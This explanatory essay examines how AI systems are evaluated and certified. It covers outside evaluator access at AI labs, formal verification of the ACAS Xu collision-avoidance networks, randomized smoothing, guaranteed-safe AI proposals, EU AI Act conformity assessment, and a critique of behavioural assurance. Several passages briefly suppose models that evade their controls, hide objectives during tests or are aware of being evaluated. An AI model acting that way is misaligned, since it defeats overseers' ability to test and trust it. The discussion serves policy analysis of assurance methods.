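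Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Assessors do have more freedom to publish than they had a year earlier, when contract terms quoted in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) required them to get written approval before publishing anything and treated the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. Under the new agreements, assessors publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says OpenAI has also agreed to let Apollo explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This helps readers discount the evaluators' conclusions according to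 what they were not allowed to examine.

### Claims that inside access supports

This kind of access helps most with claims about how a developer made a model, because it can include the training data and source code. It can also help indirectly with claims about how a model handles kinds of input that weren't tested. If Apollo found that OpenAI's training rewards models for evading their controls, an assessor would have reason to raise her estimate of how many models have a hidden fault.

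Outside evaluators can examine models before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that testing only the final version could not have caught some of the 2026 incidents, because they arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every use of a model. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it does such evaluations, but the point about timing is hard to dispute.

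These arrangements give less support to claims about what happens when a model is later modified. None of the four areas in Apollo's pilot involves retraining a model to see which abilities return. OpenAI did retrain its gpt-oss models before publishing their weights, to see how dangerous an attacker could make them, but it asked outside assessors to criticise its method rather than repeat the work. OpenAI says their feedback changed the final procedure, and it recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the others.

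It is less clear whether developers usually respond like this. Casper, who had argued for deeper access in 2024, later studied the question with three colleagues. Their Belfer Center report, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, covers 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026. In those reports, 179 findings met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented and attributed to the finding.

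Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so, or without crediting whoever found them, so the true share of ignored findings could be much lower than 86%. Casper and colleagues measured only what the public can check, but a buyer has only that information too. If a certificate cites an outside evaluation, she needs to know what the evaluators found, whether the developer changed anything in response, and whether anyone tested the changed model.

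## An aircraft collision-avoidance network: proof in place of testing

Probes and outside evaluators can make a hidden fault less likely. If a network is small enough, an assessor can sometimes rule out a particular fault by proving that no input in a stated region produces it. Much of the research on such proofs has used one example, ACAS Xu, a system that steers unmanned aircraft away from other aircraft.

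ACAS Xu gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft may carry on, or a weak (1.5 degrees a second) or strong (3 degrees a second) turn to the left or right. The original design looks up the advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which may be too large for certified aircraft hardware. In an early prototype, researchers replaced the table with 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. Each network handles one combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft are too close in height. It takes five numbers as input and scores each piece of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Each network has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 weights.

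Engineers had already tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, argue that such tests cannot show that the networks never give faulty advice, because there are always more inputs between the tested ones. They set out to prove statements about every input in a region. One of these is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards this one, the network never advises "clear of conflict". As a formula, the property is

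if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v ≥ 980 and w ≥ 960,

then the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest

where

- ρ is the distance between the aircraft in feet,
- θ is the direction of the other aircraft in radians, with 0 meaning straight ahead,
- ψ is the other aircraft's heading relative to this one's, with π (about 3.14) meaning the opposite way,
- v and w are the speeds of this aircraft and the other one in feet per second.

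### Turning a network into linear problems

Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit is on and passes the sum to the next layer. Otherwise it is off and passes on 0. Once we know which units are on, each output is a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant. We can then look for an input that breaks the property by solving linear equations and inequalities, which computers do quickly.

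A toy network shows how this works. It takes a number x between 0 and 3 and has two units, A = max(0, x) and B = max(0, x − 1). Its output is A − 2B, and an assessor wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Since x is never negative, A always equals x. If B is off, the output equals x, which is at most 1. If B is on, x is at least 1 and the output is x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x, which is also at most 1. These two short calculations prove that the output stays within the limit for all of the infinitely many possible inputs.

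With 300 units there are 2^300 combinations of on and off, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues avoid checking nearly all of them:

1. The solver looks for a violation, which here means an input in the region for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score.
2. It treats each unit's sum and output as separate variables and at first lets them disagree. It finds values that satisfy the linear conditions, then repairs the disagreements one at a time.
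3. If it has had to repair the same unit five times, it splits the problem in two, one with the unit on and one with it off.
4. It keeps narrowing the range of values that each variable could take. This often shows that other units must be on or must be off. After splits on about 10% of the units, the rest were often settled.
5. It stops when it finds a violating input or when every branch has ended in a contradiction. If every branch has, no violating input exists.

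For the head-on property, the solver needed 52,080 splits across 42 networks and took just under 8 hours in total. The table gives the results for all ten properties. The times exclude checks the solver did not finish.

| Situation and required advice | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower aircraft: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, unfinished for 4 | 110 hours |
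| The same: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| Aircraft ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
| Slower aircraft ahead, flying the same way: never "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks | 3.5 hours |
| Aircraft near and approaching from the left: strong right | Proved for 1 network | 5.4 hours |
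| Aircraft sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | Unfinished for 1 network | |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |
| Aircraft nearby after "weak right": strong left | Proved for 1 network | 28 hours |
| Aircraft far away after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | Proved for 1 network | 5.5 hours |

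The two properties that failed did so for different reasons. One property was wrong, because the 35 networks that gave "clear of conflict" the worst score were behaving acceptably, given their strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. The other failure revealed a real fault, an input on which the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had shown the same disagreement, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to address it.

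### Why alternatives no longer matter

The toy lender's two models disagreed about an applicant nobody had tested, whereas a proof covers every input in its region. Two networks that satisfy the head-on property can have different weights and training data and give different advice outside the property's region, but neither will advise "clear of conflict" inside it.

The assessor therefore doesn't need to estimate how common the fault is among candidate models. A model with this fault could not pass a correct proof, so none of the models that passed would have it. Evaluation awareness would not help a faulty model either, because the network's advice depends only on its five inputs, and the proof covers every combination of them in the region, whether it occurs in a test or a flight.

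If somebody retrains the network, the assessor needs a new proof, but she can run the same check on the new weights. The proof covers only inputs inside the region, and it is only as useful as the property it proves.

### Correct advice and safe flight

The head-on property does little to prevent collisions. At the speeds it describes, two aircraft 1,800 feet apart would meet in less than a second, too soon for a turn of 3 degrees a second to help. Showing that the aircraft stay apart requires analysing the whole encounter, including how an aircraft moves after each piece of advice.

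In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) did this for the same 45 networks. They made the task easy for the system by assuming perfect sensors, instant turns and another aircraft that flies straight at a constant speed. They started from every possible near-collision, where the two aircraft are less than 500 feet apart at the same height, and worked backwards to see whether it could have begun with the aircraft out of range of each other. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. They then replayed any near-collision they found on the original networks, without rounding.

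They usually found a real one in under a minute. In one encounter, the network turned the aircraft back into danger after it had already left the other's path.

Random simulation was much worse at finding such cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters in which the aircraft started at different heights. A batch contained 0.07 near-collisions on average, so most must have contained none. The rule of three would give an upper limit of two near-collisions per million encounters for a batch with none. That limit is correct, since the true rate was about one in 20 million. But an operator whose drones often meet the dangerous kind of encounter would need to know about it, and only the search reliably finds it.

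Bak and Tran proved safety for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. The proof applies to a version of the system that rounds its inputs, so a manufacturer would have to build the rounding into the real system. The proof also covers the distance between aircraft only at one-second intervals, and at these speeds two aircraft could pass within 500 feet of each other between those moments. Bak and Tran say their method could be extended to cover the time in between.

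### How large a network researchers can verify

Katz and colleagues showed that checking such a property is NP-complete, so the time needed may grow exponentially with the size of the network. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), a paper on a different approach, that exact methods had not yet scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 units.

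Researchers now compare their tools in an annual competition. The 2025 problems still included ACAS Xu, along with VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. A typical problem is to determine whether any sufficiently small change to one image can alter the network's answer. Across such small changes, many units stay on or stay off, so even a large network may need few splits. But a problem can be included in the competition without any tool solving it. The organisers' report, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), calls neural network verification "an open problem".

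The winning tool calculates a range that is certain to contain each unit's value, and splits the problem when the ranges are too wide. In the simplest version, the toy network's A lies between 0 and 3 and B between 0 and 2, so the output lies between −4 and 3. This range is correct but too wide to prove that the output stays within the limit of 1.5, even though the real range is −1 to 1. Better tools calculate narrower ranges.

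The tools can also make mistakes. A correct result earns 10 points in the competition and a wrong one loses 150, but the organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must produce an input that demonstrates it.

*Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the original method to convolutional networks, which are widely used for images, and cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign of the method's potential. Even VGG-16, a large convolutional network, is far smaller than a leading language model.

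### Random tests that certify a neighbourhood

Cohen and colleagues combine random testing with a theorem, which lets them certify networks too large for an exact proof. They can build a smoothed classifier from any image classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the original classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise in each pixel value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1.

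Suppose the original classifier would answer "cat" for a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. The smoothed classifier then answers "cat" for every image within a distance

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

of the first one. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area below it. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.326 and R is about 1.16. An attacker could then change 100 pixel values by 29 levels each, on the usual scale of 0 to 255, without changing the answer.

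The theorem works because a small change to the image moves the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. After a change of distance d, the share of "cat" answers is still at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ turns a point on the bell curve back into a share. In the example, a change of 0.5 leaves the share at 91% or more. It can't fall to half until the change reaches 1.16.

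Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues ran the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and used the results to set a lower limit on p with 99.9% confidence. The sampling conditions that are hard to meet on public roads are met here because the assessor generates the noise. If all 100,000 answers agree, p is at least 0.99993, and R is about 1.9 for σ = 0.5. This is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at that σ and confidence level, even for a classifier that always gives the same answer.

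Cohen and colleagues prove that for any change larger than R, some original classifier with the same p has a smoothed version that changes its answer. An assessor who knows only p therefore can't certify the answer beyond R.

The guarantee also comes with lower accuracy. With σ = 0.5, a smoothed classifier classified 57% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 76% for D'Amour and colleagues' ordinary networks of the same design. For 37% of the photographs, it was both correct and certified to a distance of 1.0. The neighbourhood leaves out many everyday changes. Brightening every value in a standard 224-by-224 colour image by 1% of the full scale moves it a distance of 3.9, more than three times the radius in the example. Changes like those in D'Amour and colleagues' stress tests would mostly fall outside the neighbourhood too.

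### Properties that nobody can write down

Both methods need a precise statement of what the model must do. Engineers can define "straight ahead" with a few inequalities, but nobody can yet define "harmless" for a language model this way. The same instructions for handling a chemical may protect one reader and help another poison somebody, so the definition would have to cover the reader's intentions and what happens next. An assessor could replace the definition with a rule that a second model must mark the answer as acceptable, but a proof would then inherit the second model's mistakes.

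Even a well-defined property may not hold exactly on a real computer. Reluplex's method assumes exact arithmetic, but the aircraft's computer rounds numbers. The solver also rounds to save time. Katz and colleagues monitored the resulting error but acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result. An assessor could allow for rounding by requiring "clear of conflict" to lose to another advisory by more than any possible rounding error.

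Ordinary software is easier to specify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, work that used to take experts years. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 points where such tests enter the code. They show that for every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on a modelled processor and operating system.

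Claude wrote these proofs about the libraries, but nobody has proved anything comparable about Claude. Unlike harm from a conversation, a crash is a definite event in a machine whose rules engineers wrote down.

Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus, who work for a company that sells software verification, welcome AI-written proofs as a way of finding bugs. But in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) they stress that a checked proof shows only that a particular model of the code meets a particular specification. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, they argue, the main difficulty becomes choosing the model and the specification.

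### The case for guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach to powerful AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, argues that AI may soon be at least as critical to safety as power stations or aircraft and should meet standards at least as strict. Above some level of risk or ability, developers would have to provide evidence strong enough to justify high confidence that a system is safe.

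Their proposal has three parts: a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to that model. Bak and Tran's analysis has the same structure, with a set of equations for two aircraft as the world model and a minimum separation of 500 feet as the specification.

Critics doubt that anyone can build the first two parts for a system that deals with people. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that proofs apply to symbols, and that our models of biology and society are far too rough for strong guarantees about the physical world. The ACAS Xu results lend this objection some support. Two aircraft flying in simple curves are about as easy to model as anything an AI system might control, yet Bak and Tran had to assume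 perfect sensors and a pilot who never turns.

Supporters can reply that a guarantee under stated assumptions is better than a test score, because outsiders can examine the assumptions and engineers can monitor whether they hold in use. This argument is convincing for a drone or a power grid, where the important quantities are measurable. For a general-purpose chatbot, making proofs easier to produce has not solved the problem of writing the specification. In some cases a developer can avoid this problem by having the chatbot write an ordinary program for the critical task, then proving that program correct and certifying it instead of the chatbot.

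## The EU AI Act: what a conformity assessment certifies

Regulators certified products with a few fixed tests long before anyone sold AI models. American crash-test rules, for example, mostly use a speed of 35 miles (56 km) an hour. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) explains why one speed can be enough. Newton's laws link the force on a car to how sharply it slows down, so a car that protects its passengers in a crash at 100 km/h will probably protect them at lower speeds too.

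They argue that deep learning has no such link, because a network can rely on any pattern that helped it in training. In their example, a regulator tests a talking toy with six requests, three of them dangerous. The word "help" appears in all three dangerous requests and in none of the safe ones. A toy that refuses every request containing "help" passes the test, but it may still give bomb-making instructions to a child who asks without using that word. Stanovsky and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently know whether a test set of any size indicates how a deep learning model will behave in future.

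### How far the argument goes

Physics justifies extending a crash-test pass to the same kind of crash at lower speeds, but other kinds of crash need their own tests. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, took seven small SUVs with its top rating for a crash at the front corner on the driver's side. When it crashed the same models at the front corner on the passenger's side, only one did well enough for the top rating. The laws of motion are the same on both sides of a car, but a manufacturer can strengthen just the side that the test hits.

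A test can also support a prediction without any causal theory. Doctors prescribed lithium for decades based on trials, without knowing how it worked. The rule of three likewise requires random sampling but no explanation of why the model fails. Suppose 40% of the dangerous requests children actually make lack the word "help". If the regulator draws ten of them at random, the toy's rule has a 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, chance of passing all ten.

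Stanovsky and colleagues reply that developers adjust their models until they pass, so even hidden tests lose their value. Drawing fresh samples and counting attempts can largely solve this problem. A more serious problem, which they do not stress, is that a new toy has no users yet, so the regulator has no real requests to sample and must write some herself or run a supervised trial.

Stanovsky and colleagues' argument is strongest when a model meets inputs of a different kind from those tested. Miller and colleagues found that ordinary test scores were no longer a good guide to performance on tumour slides from a new hospital, and an assessor would have had no theory as dependable as Newton's to predict this. Stanovsky and colleagues would therefore require a person to approve every high-risk decision, however well the model does in tests. They accept that this person may end up approving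 decisions without properly checking them.

### A hiring tool under the Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software and credit scoring as examples. Before a company can sell a tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs, it has to meet a list of requirements, put the tool through a conformity assessment, sign a declaration that the tool complies, and attach the CE mark also found on toys and kettles.

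Article 9 requires a risk management system. The developer must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse, then reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the tool against metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand. This comes close to requiring a fixed test set, but the Act lets the developer choose the metrics and thresholds.

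Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout the tool's life, and the developer has to state the accuracy in the instructions. If the tool gets 90% of 1,000 randomly drawn applications right, the 95% margin of error is about 2 percentage points. If only 50 of those applicants belong to a particular ethnic group, the test measures accuracy for that group much less precisely, with a margin of about 8 points.

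A correct answer is also hard to define for a hiring tool. The test labels are usually recruiters' past decisions, so a high score shows that the tool agrees with those recruiters. According to a 2018 Reuters report, Amazon abandoned an experimental tool that had learned from ten years of CVs, mostly from men, and marked down CVs containing the word "women's". The tool could have scored well for doing this on a test set labelled with recruiters' past decisions.

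Article 10 addresses this by requiring training and test sets to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the developer intends the tool to be used on. The developer must also record where the data came from and look for bias. Measuring bias between ethnic groups usually requires knowing who belongs to which group, and EU law restricts the use of data on ethnicity. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets employers who use a high-risk tool process such data to detect bias, under strict conditions. Previously the Act gave this permission only to developers.

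Finally, Article 17 requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for design, testing, data handling and record-keeping, with named people responsible for them.

| Duty | What a test set can check | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Whether the tool meets the chosen thresholds | Whether the developer looked for other risks, and why it chose those thresholds |
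| Data governance (Article 10) | Some effects of bad data on the outputs | Where the data came from, who labelled them and whom they leave out |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Error rates on random samples and stress tests | Protection against tampering with the training data |
| Quality management (Article 17) | Almost nothing | Written procedures, and signs that staff follow them |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Performance on fresh samples from use | Complaints, incident reports and changes to the tool |

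An AI system can pass every output test and still violate the Act because of how its developer built it. Under one of the Act's assessment procedures, a developer whose training data do not meet the requirements must retrain the system before applying for a new assessment, regardless of its error rate.

### Who carries out the assessment

The developer of a hiring tool carries out the conformity assessment itself. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, developers of high-risk systems for employment, credit, education and several other uses follow a procedure called internal control. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* lists the steps. The developer verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, examines its technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its design process matches that documentation.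 Nobody else has to test the tool or read the documentation before the tool goes on sale.

Some other systems need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. The developer of a face-recognition system can use internal control only if it has fully applied the official technical standards. If those standards do not exist and the Commission has issued no substitute, it has to use a notified body. The hiring tool's developer assesses its own system even when the standards are missing. AI in products that already have their own safety laws follows the assessment procedure in those laws, which usually involves a notified body for medical software such as the eye-screening system.

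Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body reads the technical documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the training and test data. It can demand further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if it is not satisfied with the developer's. It can visit the premises where the developer builds the system, and it carries out periodic audits after issuing a certificate.

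The notified body can request access to the trained model and its weights only after exhausting every other reasonable means of checking, and it must give reasons for the request. This protects trade secrets, but it can also cause the notified body to miss some faults. If the test results are good and the records are in order, it has little reason to ask for the weights, yet Lee and colleagues' models that matched on Korean text differed only in ways that retraining would reveal. The evaluators now working inside AI companies start with more access, which the companies granted voluntarily.

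### Standards and the presumption of conformity

"Appropriate" accuracy is too vague for an engineer to test. The details are supposed to come from harmonised standards, technical documents that recognised European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A system that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. An authority can still show that the system breaks the law, but it has to find the evidence.

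A presumption of this kind determines which party has to argue what. It does not itself make a hidden fault less likely, but a good standard might, by requiring tests or records that a careless developer would otherwise skip.

Most of the standards do not exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 from two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026. It covers quality management, or how a company should organise its work. The standards for measuring accuracy and robustness were still in development.

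CEN and CENELEC, the private organisations that write the standards, decide which faults a developer has to look for. If a standard on bias required a comparison of men and women but nothing on age, a hiring tool could meet it and still unfairly reject older applicants. In July 2025 a non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions, that the Commission had not done enough to make the standard-writing process open and inclusive.

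The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in her decision of November 25, 2026, according to *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (European Ombudsman, 2026). The Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them and is working to involve civil society more. But she encouraged it to use its influence to make the standards bodies more transparent, a request she published two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her suggestions do not bind the Commission.

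### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems partly because of the missing standards. The amending regulation, signed on July 8, 2026, moved the starting date for uses such as hiring and lending from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products with their own safety laws, the date is now August 2, 2028, a year later than before. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only given itself more time.

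No developer has to put a hiring tool through this assessment until December 2027, and some tools will not need one even after that. If a company first sells a tool to private employers in November 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment, as long as it does not significantly change the design.

That exemption makes sense for mass-produced machines, since the units are much alike. Trained models are less uniform. D'Amour and colleagues' fifty image classifiers shared one design, but their performance on pixelated images differed considerably. Developers and regulators could also reasonably disagree about whether retraining a hiring tool on newer CVs changes its design.

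### Changes after the assessment

Once a system has passed, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. A change is substantial if the developer did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, changes that the developer described in the original documentation do not count as substantial.

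If the hiring tool retrains itself every month on the latest hiring decisions, the developer can plan for this in the first assessment and avoid twelve new ones a year. Whether that is safe depends on the plan. Fraser and colleagues found that even harmless further training made language models less safe, so a sensible plan would require each new version to pass a test on freshly drawn applications before anyone uses it. If the plan described only the retraining schedule, the original result would carry over to models that nobody had examined.

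The tool may also change without its developer doing anything, if it runs on another company's language model and that company updates the model. The amended Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the tool's developer needs to comply. Advance warning of updates would be an obvious thing to include.

Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on how the tool performs after it is sold. The Commission was going to impose a template for the monitoring plan, but it now has until September 2, 2027, three months before the rules start to apply to hiring, to publish guidance with a voluntary template.

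Monitoring can reveal faults that appear only in real use, if someone can observe them. An employer, like a lender, sees results only for the people it accepts, so a tool that wrongly rejects good applicants may still appear to work very well. The employer could find these mistakes by having recruiters read a random sample of the rejected CVs without seeing the tool's ranking.

### The most capable general-purpose models

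General-purpose models such as GPT and Claude do not go through a conformity assessment or carry a CE mark. Article 55 applies to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

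These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. By October it had not asked for any harmonised standards on general-purpose models. Instead, it refers developers to a code of practice, which they can rely on to show that they comply. However, according to the European Parliament timeline, only a harmonised standard brings a presumption of conformity.

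Article 55 sets no pass mark, so complying with it does not certify that a model passed its tests. The tests are meant to find risks so that the developer can reduce them, and a developer that finds and reports a serious fault may be complying better than one that finds nothing.

### Does the law ask for proof that a fault is absent?

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that laws increasingly require evidence that a model lacks some dangerous property, such as a hidden objective or a tendency to escape control. Behavioural tests cannot provide this evidence, because a model that hides its objective during the test produces the same results as a model with no hidden objective. They accept that such tests are often enough for claims about bias or robustness to specified inputs.

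They examined 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks, and estimated how much access to the model the evidence accepted under each one requires. Their five-step scale runs from outputs only, through documents, partial internals and full access, to state powers. They compared this with the access that outside evaluators routinely get, and call the difference the audit gap. They rated each one green if there is no gap, amber if special access arrangements could close it, and red if current methods could not. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a voluntary testing scheme, is even partly green.

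The argument about hidden objectives is sound, and it is the same argument that applies to the hidden-unsafe models in the candidate pool. The evidence that laws require proof of absence is much weaker, because most of it comes from the coding.

SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced models, mainly requires developers to publish how they assessed catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Seth and Sankarapu record these explicit requirements, then add an "implicit technical assumption" that developers can show the absence of various dangers. By the end of the entry, they treat the absence of hidden objectives as something "the statute requires". But the law requires developers only to describe their risk assessment, not to prove that there is no risk.

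The colours also do not follow from the stated access levels. SB 53, Article 55 and South Korea's AI law all have the code for outputs plus documents, but SB 53 is red and the other two are amber. SB 53's more severe rating must come from the assumption Seth and Sankarapu added.

They tested their result by recolouring five doubtful amber rows, and the result held. But they kept the claims about hidden objectives in every version, so at least one gap was bound to remain. It would have been more informative to have other people read the laws and mark any passage that requires proof of absence.

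Seth and Sankarapu's paper also has smaller problems. They checked only four of the table's 21 rows against the legal texts, and the red row for the AI Act's high-risk rules was not one of them. In the text, they count four red rows instead of the table's three because they list a vetoed Californian bill twice. They count a United Arab Emirates strategy among the instruments adopted after 2019, though their own reference dates it to 2017. They also write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but the law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

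Their remedy is a pilot scheme in which a developer supports a claim with three kinds of internal evidence, and an outside body reproduces each one in a secure computing environment. One is a probe that must rank a random case of concealment above a random honest one at least 95% of the time. The others are an experiment that disables parts of the model and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. The pilot seems worth trying, but it accepts only claims that a model reliably does something in a stated context, such as refusing to help make biological weapons, so it would not certify the absence of a hidden objective either.

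### Conformity as a legal status

Lawyers reply to this argument that conformity is a legal status given to a product whose maker has followed certain steps, and was never meant as proof. An authority can withdraw that status when new evidence appears. Seth and Sankarapu concede a similar point, that the gap may exist partly by design because regulators in other fields also rely on documented procedures when they cannot be certain.

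Article 82 of the Act supports the reply. It covers high-risk systems that comply with every requirement and still endanger people, and it lets authorities order the developer to remove the danger or take the system off the market. The article would be unnecessary if the Act treated compliance as equivalent to safety.

Customers may read more into the declaration than it means in law. An employer who sees the CE mark on a hiring tool may assume that an independent expert has checked it for bias, when only the seller has assessed it. In theory anyone can challenge the tool's status, but that protects people only if somebody is able to do so. A rejected applicant sees one decision and has no access to the tool, the data or the technical file. In practice, the challenge has to come from a national authority with the staff to investigate, and the delay in setting up those authorities was another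 of the EU's reasons for postponing the rules.

The declaration is still useful evidence about how the developer made the tool, because the developer can be fined for a false one and has to keep the documents that could prove it false. A notified body's certificate is better evidence, since someone other than the seller has read those documents. Neither states a failure rate. A buyer who wants one needs the developer's test results and an explanation of how the developer drew the sample.

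### California, Singapore and proposals in the United States

SB 53 relies on disclosure. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report on each new model before or when they release it, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. They don't have to involve any, whereas SB 53's vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits. But SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that claimed more than its tests showed could face a penalty. No other scheme covered here addresses such overclaiming as directly.

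AI Verify combines technical tests with a questionnaire about the company's procedures. The tests cover properties that an assessor can define and measure, such as accuracy for different groups or robustness to specified changes in the input. Its creators say it does not guarantee that a tested system is safe or free of bias. Seth and Sankarapu consider its claims the best supported by evidence in their collection, largely because those claims are so limited.

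American proposals for third-party testing, by a body independent of the developer and the customer, differ mainly in what a developer would gain by passing. The VET AI Act, a bill first introduced in the US Senate in 2024, would have the standards agency NIST write voluntary guidelines for outside assessors, and a good assessment would give a company no legal advantage. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed letting developers use certification by an approved private body to help defend themselves in some lawsuits over injuries or damage. That would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but it would also make a weak certificate more harmful, because an injured person would have to overcome it in court, probably with much less access to the model than the certifier had.
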